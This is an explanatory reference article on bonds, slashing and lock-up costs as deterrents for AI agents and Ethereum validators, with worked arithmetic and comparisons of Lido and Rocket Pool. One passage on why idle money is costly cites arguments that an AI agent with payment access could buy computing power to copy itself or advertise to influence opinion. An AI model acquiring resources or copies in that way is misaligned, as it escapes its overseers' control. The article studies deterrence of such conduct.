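# Locked Collateral, Liquid Staking and Deterrence

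## What a bond costs an agent, and which part of it deters

A bond is money or tokens that an agent deposits and loses, wholly or partly, if someone shows that it broke the rules. The agent may be a person, a company or a piece of software. Building contractors, for example, have long posted performance bonds with their clients. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, a program holds the deposit, which is usually called stake. If somebody submits proof of misconduct, the program automatically destroys or seizes part of the stake, a penalty known as slashing.

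Researchers now propose bonds for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and spend money without a person approving each step. The reasons are partly legal. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers agents that nobody can trace to an accountable owner, and cites Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof problem", in which liability deters an actor only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. A bond partly solves this by collecting the money before the work starts.

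A depositor loses the use of the money while it is locked. Blockchain developers have built several ways to restore some of that use. Liquid staking gives the depositor a tradable token that represents the locked deposit, lending markets accept such tokens as collateral, and restaking pledges the same deposit to additional services. All of these make a bond cheaper to hold. Whether they also weaken its deterrent effect depends on who bears the loss when the deposit is slashed.

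### Forfeiture and the collateral ratio

A bond's strength is usually measured by its collateral ratio, the size of the bond divided by the value it protects. A bond of 100,000 that guards 80,000 of a client's money has a ratio of 1.25. The ratio also depends on how many claims the bond must cover at once, as a recent design for AI agents shows. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a system in which the operator of an AI agent locks dollar-backed tokens in a vault on a blockchain. Before the agent can act on a database, for example, a contract sets which records it may change, how a failed change will be repaired, and how to calculate the payout, up to a cap, for any remaining damage. For ordinary database updates, the cap is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000. The ratio is therefore ten for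 a single claim at the cap, but falls to one if ten such claims arrive together.

They then varied the size of the bond while injecting faults into simulated database work. A bond of half the payout cap left 6,260 units of harm uncompensated. A bond equal to the cap left 4,760, and larger bonds did no better because the payout cap had become the limit. As the bond grew, the share of it in use fell from 67% to 3%. The idle part helped only when failures came in bursts. A bond of ten times the cap covered eight simultaneous failures but fell short at sixteen. Keeping that collateral idle has a cost, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out of the dollar costs they report for running the system.

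Their experiment measures compensation, not deterrence, because a test program produced the faults and no agent weighed a gain from cheating against the loss of its bond. The design allows either the operator or an outside surety (a guarantor) to post the bond. Whose money it is hardly matters to the victim, but it matters a great deal for deterrence. If a surety puts up the whole $10,000 and cannot recover it from the operator, an operator who fails to control the agent loses none of it. The exposure share, x, is the fraction of the stake an agent controls whose loss would fall on that agent itself. It is 1 for an operator who posts its own money and keeps the whole claim to it, and 0 for one who relies entirely on such a surety.

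### Why idle money is costly

How much an agent minds a locked deposit depends on what else it could do with the money, and an agent with open-ended goals could do a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means, including resources, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, writes that an AI system with access to payments could hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to influence how people see AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts a system that only has to fetch a coffee, for which survival is useful until the coffee arrives, with systems whose broad goals give them subgoals on far larger scales and time horizons. Such an agent would not necessarily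 do anything for money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his own goals but that he would still not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a formal version of Bostrom's claim, but proves that ranking an agent's options by the power they confer sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. For a bond to be costly, the agent need only have a good use for the money that it must forgo while the money is locked. Forfeiture deters because the money is useful in this way. Even an agent that only wanted to read Proust would need to pay for computing, as Pearson remarks, so a fine would reduce how much it could read.

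### Two conditions

The formulas and worked figures below are this reference's own arithmetic, except where the text credits a model to its authors.

An agent posts a bond of S for T years. In its own hands the money could earn a return of r a year, and the locked bond earns y. If the agent behaves, it receives S(1+y)^T at the end. To find what that payment is worth today, divide by (1+r)^T, the factor by which money would have grown outside the vault. The result is S × d, where

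d = ((1+y)/(1+r))^T.

The lock-up cost is what the agent could have earned with the bonded money, less what the bond earns while locked. Its present value is S(1−d).

Suppose the agent defects on the first day, and the enforcer catches it with probability p and takes the whole bond. The agent loses the payment it would have received at release, which is worth Sd today, so its expected loss is pSd. The day of the seizure makes no difference, because the agent could not have used the money before release.

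A working bond has to satisfy two conditions:

- The agent's pay, after its ordinary costs, must be at least S(1−d). Otherwise an honest agent does better by declining the job.
- The gain from defecting, G, must be smaller than pSd.

Posting a bond of S costs the agent S(1−d) whether it behaves or not, so that part of the bond cannot influence its choice. If detection is certain, the deterrent is the remaining Sd.

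Take a bond of 100,000 locked for one year, with certain detection.

| Return elsewhere (r) | Interest on the bond (y) | Lock-up cost | Amount that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | about 3,850 | about 96,150 |
| 100% | 0% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 4% | 3% | about 960 | about 99,040 |
| 100% | 3% | 48,500 | 51,500 |

Locking up a bond costs little for an agent whose best alternative resembles a savings account. For an agent that can double its money in a year, a one-year lock costs half the bond in present value, even if the agent is honest and gets the bond back. Paying 3% interest on the bond removes three quarters of the cost for an agent that could earn 4% elsewhere, but only about a thirtieth for one that could earn 100%.

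The difference is larger when the gain from theft is held fixed. To deter a theft worth 50,000, the bond must exceed G/(pd). If the bond earns no interest and the agent could earn 4% elsewhere, the bond must exceed 52,000, and the job must pay at least 2,000 to make locking it worthwhile. If the agent could earn 100% elsewhere, the bond must exceed 100,000 and the job must pay at least 50,000, as much as the agent could steal.

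Poor detection multiplies both the bond needed and the cost of locking it up. *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, a paper on labour markets, treats monitoring as costly to the firm and a larger bond as costless, so the efficient scheme spends nothing on monitoring and demands an enormous bond. The paper raises the objection that young workers cannot borrow enough to post it. Another objection is that locking up a larger bond costs the agent more. If the client catches only one theft in ten, the bond needed to deter a gain of 50,000 rises to 520,000 for an agent who could earn 4% on the money, and locking it up costs the agent 20,000. For an agent who could earn 100%, the bond rises to a million and the cost to 500,000. When agents have lucrative uses for their money, better detection will often be cheaper than a larger bond.

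The condition on pay also binds in practice. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a rule for AI agents' transactions that requires more collateral as estimated risk rises. The rule reduced losses by 16% to 44%, depending on its settings. A moderate setting worked best, because heavy requirements put merchants off and left fewer transactions with any cover. Pearson compares capital requirements to a tax that can drive activity elsewhere, and says American banks facing an 80% requirement would lose much of their lending to less regulated firms.

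### When a larger stake tempts more

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes the cost of locked money in a fuller model. The agent handles a volume of clients' business, earns a fee on each unit and can at any time steal a share of what it handles, then restart under a new name. It must stake an amount in proportion to that volume, and each unit of stake costs it *a* per period in forgone earnings. In a comparison of one period's payoffs, a stake of κ per unit of volume therefore deters by only κ(1−*a*), where 1−*a* corresponds to *d* above.

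In their numerical work, the agent can steal 70% of volume, earns a 6% fee and pays 0.05 to re-enter the market. At full reputation, where volume equals 1, and ignoring the cost of doing the work well, a stake of 59% of volume cancels the one-period gain from cheating if locking the stake costs nothing. If locking it costs 6% per period, the highest cost their assumptions allow at that fee, the required stake rises to about 63%.

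Over many periods, raising the stake can make cheating more tempting, because an honest agent bears the cost of the stake in every future period, whereas a cheat forfeits the stake once. Gatta and colleagues find that this happens for an agent with enough business if a exceeds the rate at which the agent discounts the next period's money. They also prove that, in the limiting case where reputation hardly changes from one period to the next, raising the stake never causes an honest agent to cheat, provided a stays below the fee. When the cost of the stake exceeds the fee, which they call "over-staking", a higher requirement might produce more defection. They leave that case to future work.

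The formula for d supports the same conclusion. Whenever y is below r, d falls towards zero as T grows. At a 100% return and no interest, locking 100,000 for five years creates a deterrent of about 3,100 at the outset. Threatening to take a deposit does not deter an agent that already expects never to get it back.

### How short a lock can be

Shortening the lock greatly reduces the cost of a bond. An agent that can earn 1,000% a year could turn each dollar into eleven in that time. Locking 100,000 for one day costs it about 655, or roughly two thirds of one per cent. The table gives the cost of longer locks, without interest, as a share of the bond.

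| Lock | r = 4% | r = 100% | r = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.65% |
| 7 days | 0.08% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 30 days | 0.32% | 5.5% | 17.9% |
| 1 year | 3.8% | 50% | 90.9% |

A bond must stay locked for the detection window, the time needed to prove misconduct before the money leaves, so a one-day lock deters only offences that somebody can prove within a day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an AI agent post a stake before taking on a task and that the client have a set period in which to dispute the work by posting a matching bond. An error that surfaces after that period can still lower the agent's reputation score, but it can no longer cost the agent its stake. A client who buys code whose faults show up after a month therefore needs a month's lock, and an agent with a 1,000% return will want extra pay of at least 18% of the bond for it.

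In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an agent can keep acting while earlier claims are open to challenge, so long as the vault covers those claims plus the largest payout the next action could trigger. A longer challenge window therefore requires the operator to post a larger bond, because more claims stay open at once. Some stakes have no fixed end. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, holds a registration stake until the agent leaves or a human adjudicator bans it. Ethereum makes those who withdraw their stake wait through an exit delay.

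Within a fixed lock, forfeiture costs the agent more as the release date approaches, because the agent has less time left to wait for its money. For an agent with a 100% return and 100,000 locked for a year without interest, forfeiture costs 50,000 on the first day, about 70,700 at six months and about 99,800 with one day to go. The deterrent is therefore weakest at the start, and a client who sizes the bond by its face value will ask for too little. The deterrent can also weaken in the last days because p falls, since an agent that defects the day before release may have its money back before anyone notices. It is prudent to keep the bond locked for a full detection window after the agent's last chance to misbehave.

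### Interest on a bond and resale of it

Interest that accrues to the locked bond, and that the agent forfeits along with it, raises d. It lowers the cost and raises the deterrent, as the 3% rows of the first table show. If y matched r, the lock would cost the agent nothing and the whole of S would deter. Somebody has to fund the interest, though, and matching a 100% return would take 100,000 a year on a bond of 100,000. Gatta and colleagues mention reinvesting the stake as one way to pay for it. Interest adds to the deterrent only if the agent can lose it. If the agent receives the 3% at the end of the year whether or not it loses the bond, then at a 4% return the lock-up cost is still about 960, but the deterrent stays at about 96,150.

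Selling the claim to the bond, or borrowing against it on terms that let the borrower walk away, works differently because it reduces the deterrent along with the lock-up cost. Suppose the agent with the 100% return posts 100,000 at 3% interest, then sells nine tenths of its claim at face value to savers who are content with 3%. It gets 90,000 back, and its exposure share x is 0.1. Its lock-up cost drops from 48,500 to 4,850, and its deterrent drops from 51,500 to 5,150. In general the cost becomes xS(1−d) and the expected loss becomes pxSd, so both shrink in proportion to x. The vault still holds 100,000 and slashing would still destroy all of it, but nine tenths of the loss would fall on the savers. The collateral ratio calculated from the vault's contents is still 1.25 against 80,000 of protected value, but an agent certain to be caught would gain by stealing anything above 5,150.

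A useful test of a bond is its lock-up cost per unit of deterrence, (1−d)/(pd). Forfeitable interest reduces this ratio. Resale doesn't change it, because x cancels out. With x at 0.1, the agent is in the same position as if it had posted a bond of 10,000. Restoring the original deterrent would then take a bond of a million, which would again put 100,000 of the agent's own money at risk and give it a lock-up cost of 48,500.

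## Ethereum staking: a bond that earns interest while locked

Since December 2020, the Ethereum blockchain has run a bonding scheme that pays interest. Validators, rather than a company, keep its ledger. They are accounts that each hold a deposit of ether (ETH, the network's currency) and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. By spring 2026 they had locked up about 38.6 million ETH, more than 30% of the supply, according to CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*. The protocol, the set of rules that every participating computer runs, pays validators in new ETH and can slash their deposits.

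### Deposit, duties and reward

A validator needs at least 32 ETH to start. Until May 2025 that was also the most that counted per validator, so a large node operator (whoever runs the validators' computers) had to run thousands of identical validators. The Pectra upgrade then raised the maximum to 2,048 ETH. These limits, and most of the penalties below, come from Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which covers the part of Pectra that governs staking. One party may hold the signing key that casts a validator's votes while another controls the withdrawal address that receives its money.

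Ethereum divides time into epochs of 6.4 minutes, or 225 a day. In every epoch, each validator votes once on the newest block and on a checkpoint. The protocol also occasionally picks each validator at random to propose a block, more often if its stake is larger. Once validators holding two thirds of the stake have voted for a checkpoint and then for the next one, the blocks before the first checkpoint become final, and users treat them as irreversible.

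The reward rate depends on how much ETH everybody has staked. Leaving aside transaction fees and tips, a validator that performs every duty earns on average about

y = 166/√T

a year, where T is the total stake in ETH. With 16 million ETH staked the rate is about 4.2%, with 24 million 3.4%, and with 38.6 million 2.7%. If the stake quadruples, the protocol pays out twice as much in total and each ETH earns half the rate. A small stake therefore attracts deposits, and the network does not have to issue ETH in proportion once it has plenty. Fines for missed votes follow the same curve. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook by Benjamin Edgington, puts the cost of missing every vote for 36 days at 0.0827 ETH for a 32 ETH validator when 16 million ETH is staked. *Staking Penalties on Ethereum’s Consensus Layer*, an analysis on the forum of the lending market Aave, gives 0.0677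 ETH at 24 million. The second figure is smaller by almost exactly the factor √(16/24).

A validator's type determines whether it can lose past interest to slashing. For the older type, the protocol regularly pays out any balance above 32 ETH to the withdrawal address, where it cannot be slashed. The newer type, which Pectra introduced, lets rewards accumulate in the stake up to 2,048 ETH, so a slashed validator can lose past interest too.

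### What the protocol takes for an offence

Validators are not slashed for going offline, but they pay small fines for missed votes. If more than a third of the stake goes offline at once, blocks stop becoming final and the protocol begins an "inactivity leak", which drains the stake of absent validators increasingly fast until those still voting hold two thirds of the total again.

Slashing applies only when a validator contradicts itself in signed messages. *Staking Penalties* lists four ways to do so:

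- proposing two different blocks for the same slot (a slot is 12 seconds);
- voting for two different checkpoints in the same epoch;
- voting for two different newest blocks while naming the same checkpoints;
- casting a vote whose span of checkpoints surrounds the span of another of its votes.

In each case the two signed messages are the proof. Any validator can include them in a block it proposes, and according to eth2book, one honest observer on the network is enough. Once both messages are public, detection is close to certain.

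The protocol then penalizes the offender in three stages. As soon as the evidence enters a block, the offender loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or 0.0078 ETH out of 32. Before Pectra this initial penalty was 1/32, or a full ETH. The higher ceiling was meant to encourage operators to merge small validators into large ones, but at the old rate a 2,048 ETH validator would have lost 64 ETH immediately, giving operators good reason not to merge. The proposer who includes the evidence earns a reward equal to the initial penalty, so an owner who reports its own validator in a block it also proposes gets that penalty back.

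About 18 days later comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others offended in the same period. For a validator with stake B it is

min(B, 3SB/T),

where S is all the stake slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after. The multiplier of three reflects the attack that the rule exists to punish. To finalise two conflicting blocks, attackers need two thirds of the stake behind each, and two such majorities must overlap by at least one third. Validators in the overlap have voted both ways. Once the slashed share reaches a third, 3S/T equals one and the penalty takes everything. Until Pectra, a rounding rule cut this penalty to zero whenever less than about 1% of the stake had offended. It now applies to every case, however small.

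In the third stage, a slashed validator must wait at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days, before it can withdraw, and throughout that time the protocol fines it as though it had missed every vote. It also has to leave through the ordinary exit queue, which releases at most 256 ETH per epoch. One reason, according to Ethereum's annotated notes on an earlier version of the rules, is that if slashing let a validator out faster, people stuck in a long queue might slash themselves to escape.

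Later upgrades have not changed this schedule. Fusaka, the December 2025 upgrade, changed how the network handles data, and its staking specification, Ethereum's *Fulu*, lists no changes to slashing. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will stop slashed validators from proposing blocks and will speed up exits, according to Ethereum's draft specification, *Gloas*. Glamsterdam was still in testing in late November 2026, when developers scheduled another trial for 15 December, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). CryptoPotato's *Ethereum’s Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* gave late January or early February as the expected date for the live network.

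### One offender, and a third of the stake

The table applies these rules to a 32 ETH validator when it offends alone and when it offends together with validators holding a third of all stake. Total stake is 38.6 million ETH in both cases.

| Penalty on 32 ETH | Slashed alone | Slashed with a third of all stake |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0078 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Correlation | 0.00008 ETH | the whole remaining balance |
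| Missed votes | 0.053 ETH over 36 days | about 0.03 ETH before the balance is gone |
| Total | 0.061 ETH (0.19%) | 32 ETH (100%) |

A lone offender has locked more than 500 times what it stands to lose. At the ETH price of early October 2026, the deposit was worth about $86,000 and the total penalty about $160. Most of the penalty is for missed votes, and about $21 is for the contradictory signature itself. A single 2,048 ETH validator would lose 4.2 ETH, or 0.21%, so size alone has little effect on the fraction lost. The second condition on a working bond, that the gain from defecting be smaller than pSd, assumed that the enforcer takes the whole bond. On Ethereum, S has to be multiplied by the fraction the protocol takes, about 0.002 for a lone offender.

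The rest of the deposit is at risk only if many validators offend together. If validators holding 10% of the stake attack together, each faces a correlation penalty of 30% of its deposit, even though an attack of that size cannot finalise a conflicting block. Each additional validator that joins raises the penalty for all the others.

Tracing the published code suggests that the penalty in the right-hand column would miss most of a group that large, though no mass slashing has tested this. The correlation penalty is applied 4,096 epochs before a validator's withdrawal date, and that date moves back when the exit queue is long. A third of the stake would need about 223 days to leave at 256 ETH per epoch, but the protocol's record of slashed stake covers only the latest 36 days. Validators near the front of the queue would be penalized while the record still included the attack, and would lose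 everything. Those with withdrawal dates more than about 55 days after the attack would be penalized when the record was empty, and would pay almost no correlation penalty. If the queue started empty, the first group would lose about 3.1 million of the attackers' 12.9 million ETH. The others would still pay the missed-vote fines for months, plus any inactivity leak. Glamsterdam's faster exits would clear a third of the stake in about 49 days, soon enough for the full penalty to reach all of it.

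### Why leaving takes time

To withdraw its stake, an honest validator joins the exit queue and keeps voting and earning rewards until its turn comes. It then waits another 256 epochs, about 27 hours, without rewards. The protocol can still slash it during this wait, so Ethereum guarantees at least that much time to detect an offence. The stake then goes to the withdrawal address.

Like the lock-up on any bond with a detection window, the exit queue leaves time to detect misconduct before the stake is withdrawn. *EIP-7922* (Kalinin, Neuder and Pai, 2025), a proposal to make the queue more flexible, describes an attacker who signs two conflicting blocks, publishes one, and releases the other only after withdrawing its stake. Because exits are limited, most of the validators who finalised a recent block still have money at risk. The designers' rule of thumb was to let about 10% of the stake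 leave in a month. The fixed cap of 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day, is now stricter, since a tenth of the 38.6 million ETH staked would need 67 days to leave.

In September 2025, Kiln, a company that runs validators for others, lost $41 million of its clients' money on a different blockchain, Solana, and withdrew all its Ethereum validators as a precaution. D'Amato and Elowsson (2025) write in *EIP-8061*, the proposal for faster exits that Glamsterdam has adopted, that this withdrawal stretched the exit queue beyond 40 days. The queue reached 45 days, the longest in more than two years, according to a headline cited in Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*.

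A similar precaution filled the exit queue again in autumn 2026. Someone had diverted under $1,000 in block rewards from 18 validators run by MetaMask, a maker of crypto wallets, to an outside address. In response, MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators holding 523,000 ETH, about $1.4 billion, on 30 September. Protos reported that the wait rose from three and a half days to almost two weeks within a day. *Ethereum’s $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) puts the queue at 166,000 ETH on 29 September and 851,000 on 2 October. On the morning of 5 October it stood at 786,275 ETH, slightly more than $2 billion, with a wait of 13 days and 16 hours, according to the Turkish news report *Ethereum'da çıkış kuyruğu uzadı*. Anyone wanting to stake again then faced a separate entry queue of 25 days. Lido, a staking pool that used MetaMask as one of its operators, expected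 exiting and staking again to take up to 45 days.

MetaMask had reason to accept the delay. Anyone who holds a validator's signing key can get that validator slashed. If a thief had done this to all 523,000 ETH at once, the correlation penalty would have been about 4%, or about 21,000 ETH ($57 million). The owners of the stake would have borne the loss, since the thief had no money in it. The queue makes leaving less effective as a precaution, because validators can still be slashed while they wait.

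D'Amato and Elowsson's change removes the fixed cap on exits and doubles the underlying rate, which makes the queue move more than four times as fast at present stake levels. October's 786,275 ETH would have cleared in about three days. They accept weaker security in exchange. A computer that has been offline must restart from a recent list of validators, and if too much of the stake on that list has since left, attackers can show the computer a false history without risking anything. With 36 million ETH staked, such a list stays safe for about 7 days under their change, down from 15.7. Kalinin and colleagues had suggested letting exits use spare capacity from previous weeks, so that a burst after a quiet period would clear quickly, but their proposal has stalled.

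### What the lock costs an owner

Ethereum's bond has no fixed term, so its cost depends on how long the owner expects to stay and how quickly they could leave. The table gives the cost, in ETH, of locking up 32 ETH, with rewards of 2.7% a year while the validator is working. The outside returns are also in ETH, so the costs exclude gains and losses from changes in ETH's price.

| Time locked | r = 4% | r = 100% | r = 1,000% |
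|---|---|---|---|
| Empty queue: 27 hours without rewards | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| October 2026: 13.7 days with rewards, then 27 hours without | 0.02 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| 2025 peak: 45 days with rewards, then 27 hours without | 0.05 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| One year with rewards | 0.40 | 15.6 | 29.0 |

An owner that would otherwise leave ETH idle in a wallet has a negative lock-up cost, because staking earns about 0.86 ETH a year. Most stakers are presumably close to this position or to the 4% column, which helps explain why nearly a third of all ETH is staked at a modest rate. An owner that could double its money every year would give up 15.6 ETH to stake for a year. It might still stake while waiting for an opportunity, because it would then risk the exit delay rather than a full year's lock-up. That delay would have cost it 0.07 ETH in a quiet week and 2.6 ETH at the 2025 peak, and the owner cannot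 know in advance how long the delay will be.

For such an owner, the 36-day wait after slashing is a heavier punishment than the fine. Having 32 ETH locked without rewards for that long costs about 0.12 ETH if the owner could earn 4% elsewhere, 2.1 ETH at 100%, and 6.8 ETH at 1,000%. The fines for a lone offence total 0.061 ETH, so at a 100% return the delay costs the owner more than thirty times as much. This holds only while the owner cannot access the value of the stake another way, such as by selling the claim to it.

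### The slashing record

By late 2023, three years after staking began, the protocol had slashed about 400 validators, and about a million were running. Blockworks' *Liquid Collective pitches efficiency standards for Ethereum validators* reported the number slashed and valued the losses at nearly $900,000, using the old penalty of 1 ETH per validator.

Almost all of these cases were accidents. eth2book attributes every slashing but one, as far as is known, to operators running the same validator keys on two machines, typically to keep a backup ready, and both machines signing. In October 2023 the protocol slashed 20 validators that the company Launchnodes ran for Lido, after the company's fallback procedures failed during connection trouble at a data centre. Correctly working software never signs contradictory messages, and many operators also check each new message against a database of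 everything the validator has signed. Fines may well have encouraged this care. Edgington thinks the old initial penalty was unduly harsh on small stakers who had misconfigured their machines, and argued for abolishing it.

In the one known deliberate case, a block proposer attacked a relay, an intermediary that passes ready-made blocks from specialist builders to proposers and hides their contents until the proposer has signed. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that two brothers had used such an attack in April 2023 to take about $25 million from traders. Their first trial ended in 2025 without a verdict. A 32 ETH deposit was worth less than $60,000 at the time, so confiscating all of it would not have deterred a theft of that size. The initial penalty was 1 ETH.

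A low count of ordinary lone offences is hard to interpret, because a validator usually gains nothing by voting twice and few people would do it even without a penalty. The record is equally uninformative about large attacks. The correlation penalty was zero in every case before Pectra, so nobody has ever lost a substantial share of a stake to it, and the absence of attacks could be due as much to the difficulty of assembling a third of all stake as to the threat of losing it. Pectra did allow one useful comparison when it cut the initial penalty by a factor of 128 in May 2025. If fear of that penalty had been restraining lone offenders, deliberate slashings should have become more common afterwards, while the rate of accidental ones would depend mainly on how carefully operators set up their backups.

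## Lido and Rocket Pool: who loses when a pooled validator is slashed

Ethereum's penalties deter a validator's operator only if the operator owns some of the stake. Many ETH holders have less than the 32 ETH a validator needs, or would rather have someone else run one. Liquid staking pools collect their deposits, pass them to node operators, and give each depositor a liquid staking token. Among these pools, Lido has traditionally spread slashing losses across all holders of its token, while Rocket Pool takes them first from the operator's own deposit.

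### A deposit at Lido

Suppose a user sends 10 ETH to Lido. A Lido contract, a program on the blockchain, immediately creates 10 stETH tokens and credits them to the user. Lido defines stETH as a share of all the ETH in the pool, so the user has no claim on any particular validator. Lido assigns the deposit to an operator, which creates and keeps the validator's signing key. The operator decides what the validator signs but cannot take the deposit, because the withdrawal address belongs to a Lido contract.

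Lido updates every stETH balance daily to pass on rewards. At the present rate of 2.7%, 10 ETH earns 0.27 ETH in a year. Under Lido's long-standing terms, the operator receives 5% of that and the Lido DAO another 5%. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, makes decisions by token vote. Lido's voting token is called LDO.) The user ends the year with about 10.24 stETH.

Losses reach holders in the same way. In the worst case, the protocol would destroy a validator's entire 32 ETH. Lido's pool holds about 9 million ETH, so the user with 10 stETH would lose about 0.000036 ETH, or ten cents at the price of early October 2026. Every holder loses the same fraction, whether or not their ETH funded the offending validator. New depositors share in losses from the moment they deposit, even if their own ETH is still in the entry queue, according to *Handling withdrawals in Lido's ETH liquid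 staking protocol*. An operator without a bond loses only its fee on that validator, about 0.04 ETH a year, and its exposure share is zero.

A large loss could lead holders to rush to redeem stETH before their balances fell. Lido would respond by switching to "bunker mode", which delays withdrawals until every balance reflects the loss (Neuder, 2023, *Magnitude and direction of Lido attack vectors*).

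stETH removes most of the lock-up cost for depositors. A holder who needs money can borrow against the token or sell it the same day instead of waiting in the exit queue, though at a discount if many people are selling. Ordinary depositors control no validators, so their freedom to sell does not by itself weaken deterrence. Deterrence is weaker because the operator who controls a validator need not own any of the ETH in it.

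### A deposit at Rocket Pool

Anyone can become a Rocket Pool operator. Under the prevailing design in late 2025, an operator deposited 8 ETH, and the pool added 24 ETH from users to make up a 32 ETH validator. The operator also posted some RPL, Rocket Pool's own token. Users receive rETH. A user's rETH balance stays fixed, and each rETH redeems for more ETH as rewards come in.

A Rocket Pool operator earns the rewards on its own 8 ETH plus a commission of 5% to 14% on the rewards from the users' 24 ETH. At a 2.7% reward rate and the top commission, that comes to about 0.31 ETH a year, or 3.8% on the operator's ETH. If the protocol slashes the validator, the loss comes out of the operator's collateral first and reaches rETH holders only once that is gone. An isolated offence costs a 32 ETH validator about 0.061 ETH, so the operator pays all of it.

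rETH holders would lose money only if the penalty exceeded 8 ETH, a quarter of the validator's balance. Ethereum's correlation penalty gets that high only if validators holding about 8% of all staked ETH offend at around the same time. Rocket Pool's validators held 589,000 ETH in December 2025. If all of them had offended together and nobody else had, each would have lost just under 5% of its balance.

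This "first-loss" arrangement differs from the resale of a bond worked out earlier. An agent that has sold nine tenths of its claim bears a tenth of any loss, however small. An operator with a first-loss bond of B bears the whole of any loss L up to B, so its expected loss, before discounting, is

p × min(L, B).

For a lone offence, a Rocket Pool operator faces the same fine as a solo staker with 32 ETH but ties up only a quarter as much money. If the operator could earn 100% a year elsewhere, locking up 8 ETH for a year would cost it about 3.9 ETH before counting its commission, compared with 15.6 ETH for locking up 32. If a third of all validators attack together and the protocol takes their entire stake, the solo staker loses 32 ETH, while the operator loses 8 ETH and its RPL, which might by then be worth very little.

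Operators can also take block rewards that belong to the pool, and Ethereum does not slash them for it. The validator that proposes a block can earn extra money from the choice and order of its transactions, and the operator can keep that money instead of passing it to the pool. Neuder points out that this may be a worse problem for pools open to any operator, because a single valuable block can be worth more than the operator's bond. Rocket Pool's *bond curves* estimates how much dishonest operators could take at different bond sizes. The worst-case damage falls quickly as the amount available for penalties rises. The analysis also says that very few operators are trying to steal.

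The bond also limits Rocket Pool's growth. Neuder (2023) observed in *Can we find Goldilocks?* that the protocol's deposit pool was regularly full because operators could not supply enough collateral to meet the demand for rETH.

### How much operators must post

Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*, compared how much capital the main pools require, per ETH of stake, to absorb losses before token holders do. Their figures are for 13 December 2025, and a zero means they found no documented requirement.

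| Pool and type of operator | Staked ETH (share of all staked ETH) | Capital per ETH of stake | What it consists of | Who can operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lido, curated | 8.64 million (24.2%), all Lido | 0 | Nothing required | Companies the DAO approves |
| Lido, Community Staking Module | included above | 0.075 | Bond, normally held as stETH | Anyone |
| ether.fi | 2.71 million (7.6%) | 0 | Nothing required | Approved operators |
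| Rocket Pool | 0.589 million (1.7%) | 0.325 | 0.25 in ETH, 0.075 in RPL | Anyone |
| StakeWise, standard | 0.357 million (1.0%), both tiers | 0.131 | 0.031 operator collateral, 0.10 reserve | Anyone |
| StakeWise, 100% tier | included above | 0.032 | Operator collateral, partly in StakeWise's own token | Approved operators |

Lido's curated operators ran about 92% of its stake at the time. Together with ether.fi's operators, they controlled nearly 30% of all staked ETH without being required to put up any capital. That is close to the third needed to stop blocks from becoming final, but these operators are dozens of separate companies that would have to conspire to do it.

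Operators in StakeWise's standard tier have less at risk than the tier's total of 0.131 suggests. Most of that total is a reserve, which exists because a depositor can create tokens worth at most 90% of a stake. The reserve protects buyers of the tokens, but it deters the operator only if the operator is also the depositor.

Lido's Community Staking Module also requires less than 0.075 per ETH from many operators. An operator's first 32 ETH validator needs a bond of 2.4 ETH, which equals 0.075 per ETH, but each further validator needs only 1.3 ETH, or 0.041 per ETH. Lido's *Context & Background* gives still lower figures for groups of verified independent stakers who run a validator jointly. They need 1.5 ETH for the first validator and 0.5 ETH, or 0.016 per ETH, for each one after that. When Lido was designing the module, its analysts aimed to cover losses, which is a separate question from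 how large a bond would deter a deliberate attack. They estimated that Lido would need a 2 ETH bond to cover all direct losses in a realistic scenario, and 4 ETH to cover most missed profits too.

### What restrains an operator without a bond

According to Neuder, a Lido operator that misbehaved would lose its future fees and its reputation. In 2023 he estimated that a typical operator ran about 10,000 validators and earned 640 ETH a year, about $1 million at the time. By 2026 rewards were lower and the operator's share was falling. An average curated operator now runs validators with about 250,000 ETH staked. With a 2.7% reward rate and the 3.5% share of rewards that most operators receive under Lido's new terms, it earns about 236 ETH a year, or $635,000, before tips and running costs.

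The value of that income depends on the operator's other opportunities. If the operator expected to keep the contract indefinitely and could earn 4% elsewhere, the fees would be worth about 5,900 ETH today. They would be worth 236 ETH if it could earn 100%, and 24 ETH at 1,000%. Running costs reduce all three amounts. Future fees are therefore a substantial restraint on an ordinary staking company but a weak one on an operator with very profitable uses for its time and money. Even the largest amount is about 2.4% of the stake the operator controls.

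Lido also knows who its curated operators are. In 2023 they were 31 organisations in different jurisdictions, and any of them could be taken to court. Neuder thinks a conspiracy among them would be difficult to organise. But the judgment-proof problem applies to them too. If Ethereum slashed all the validators of an average curated operator at once, the loss would be about 5,300 ETH ($14 million), or more than 22 years of the operator's fees. A company facing a claim that large might choose bankruptcy over paying it.

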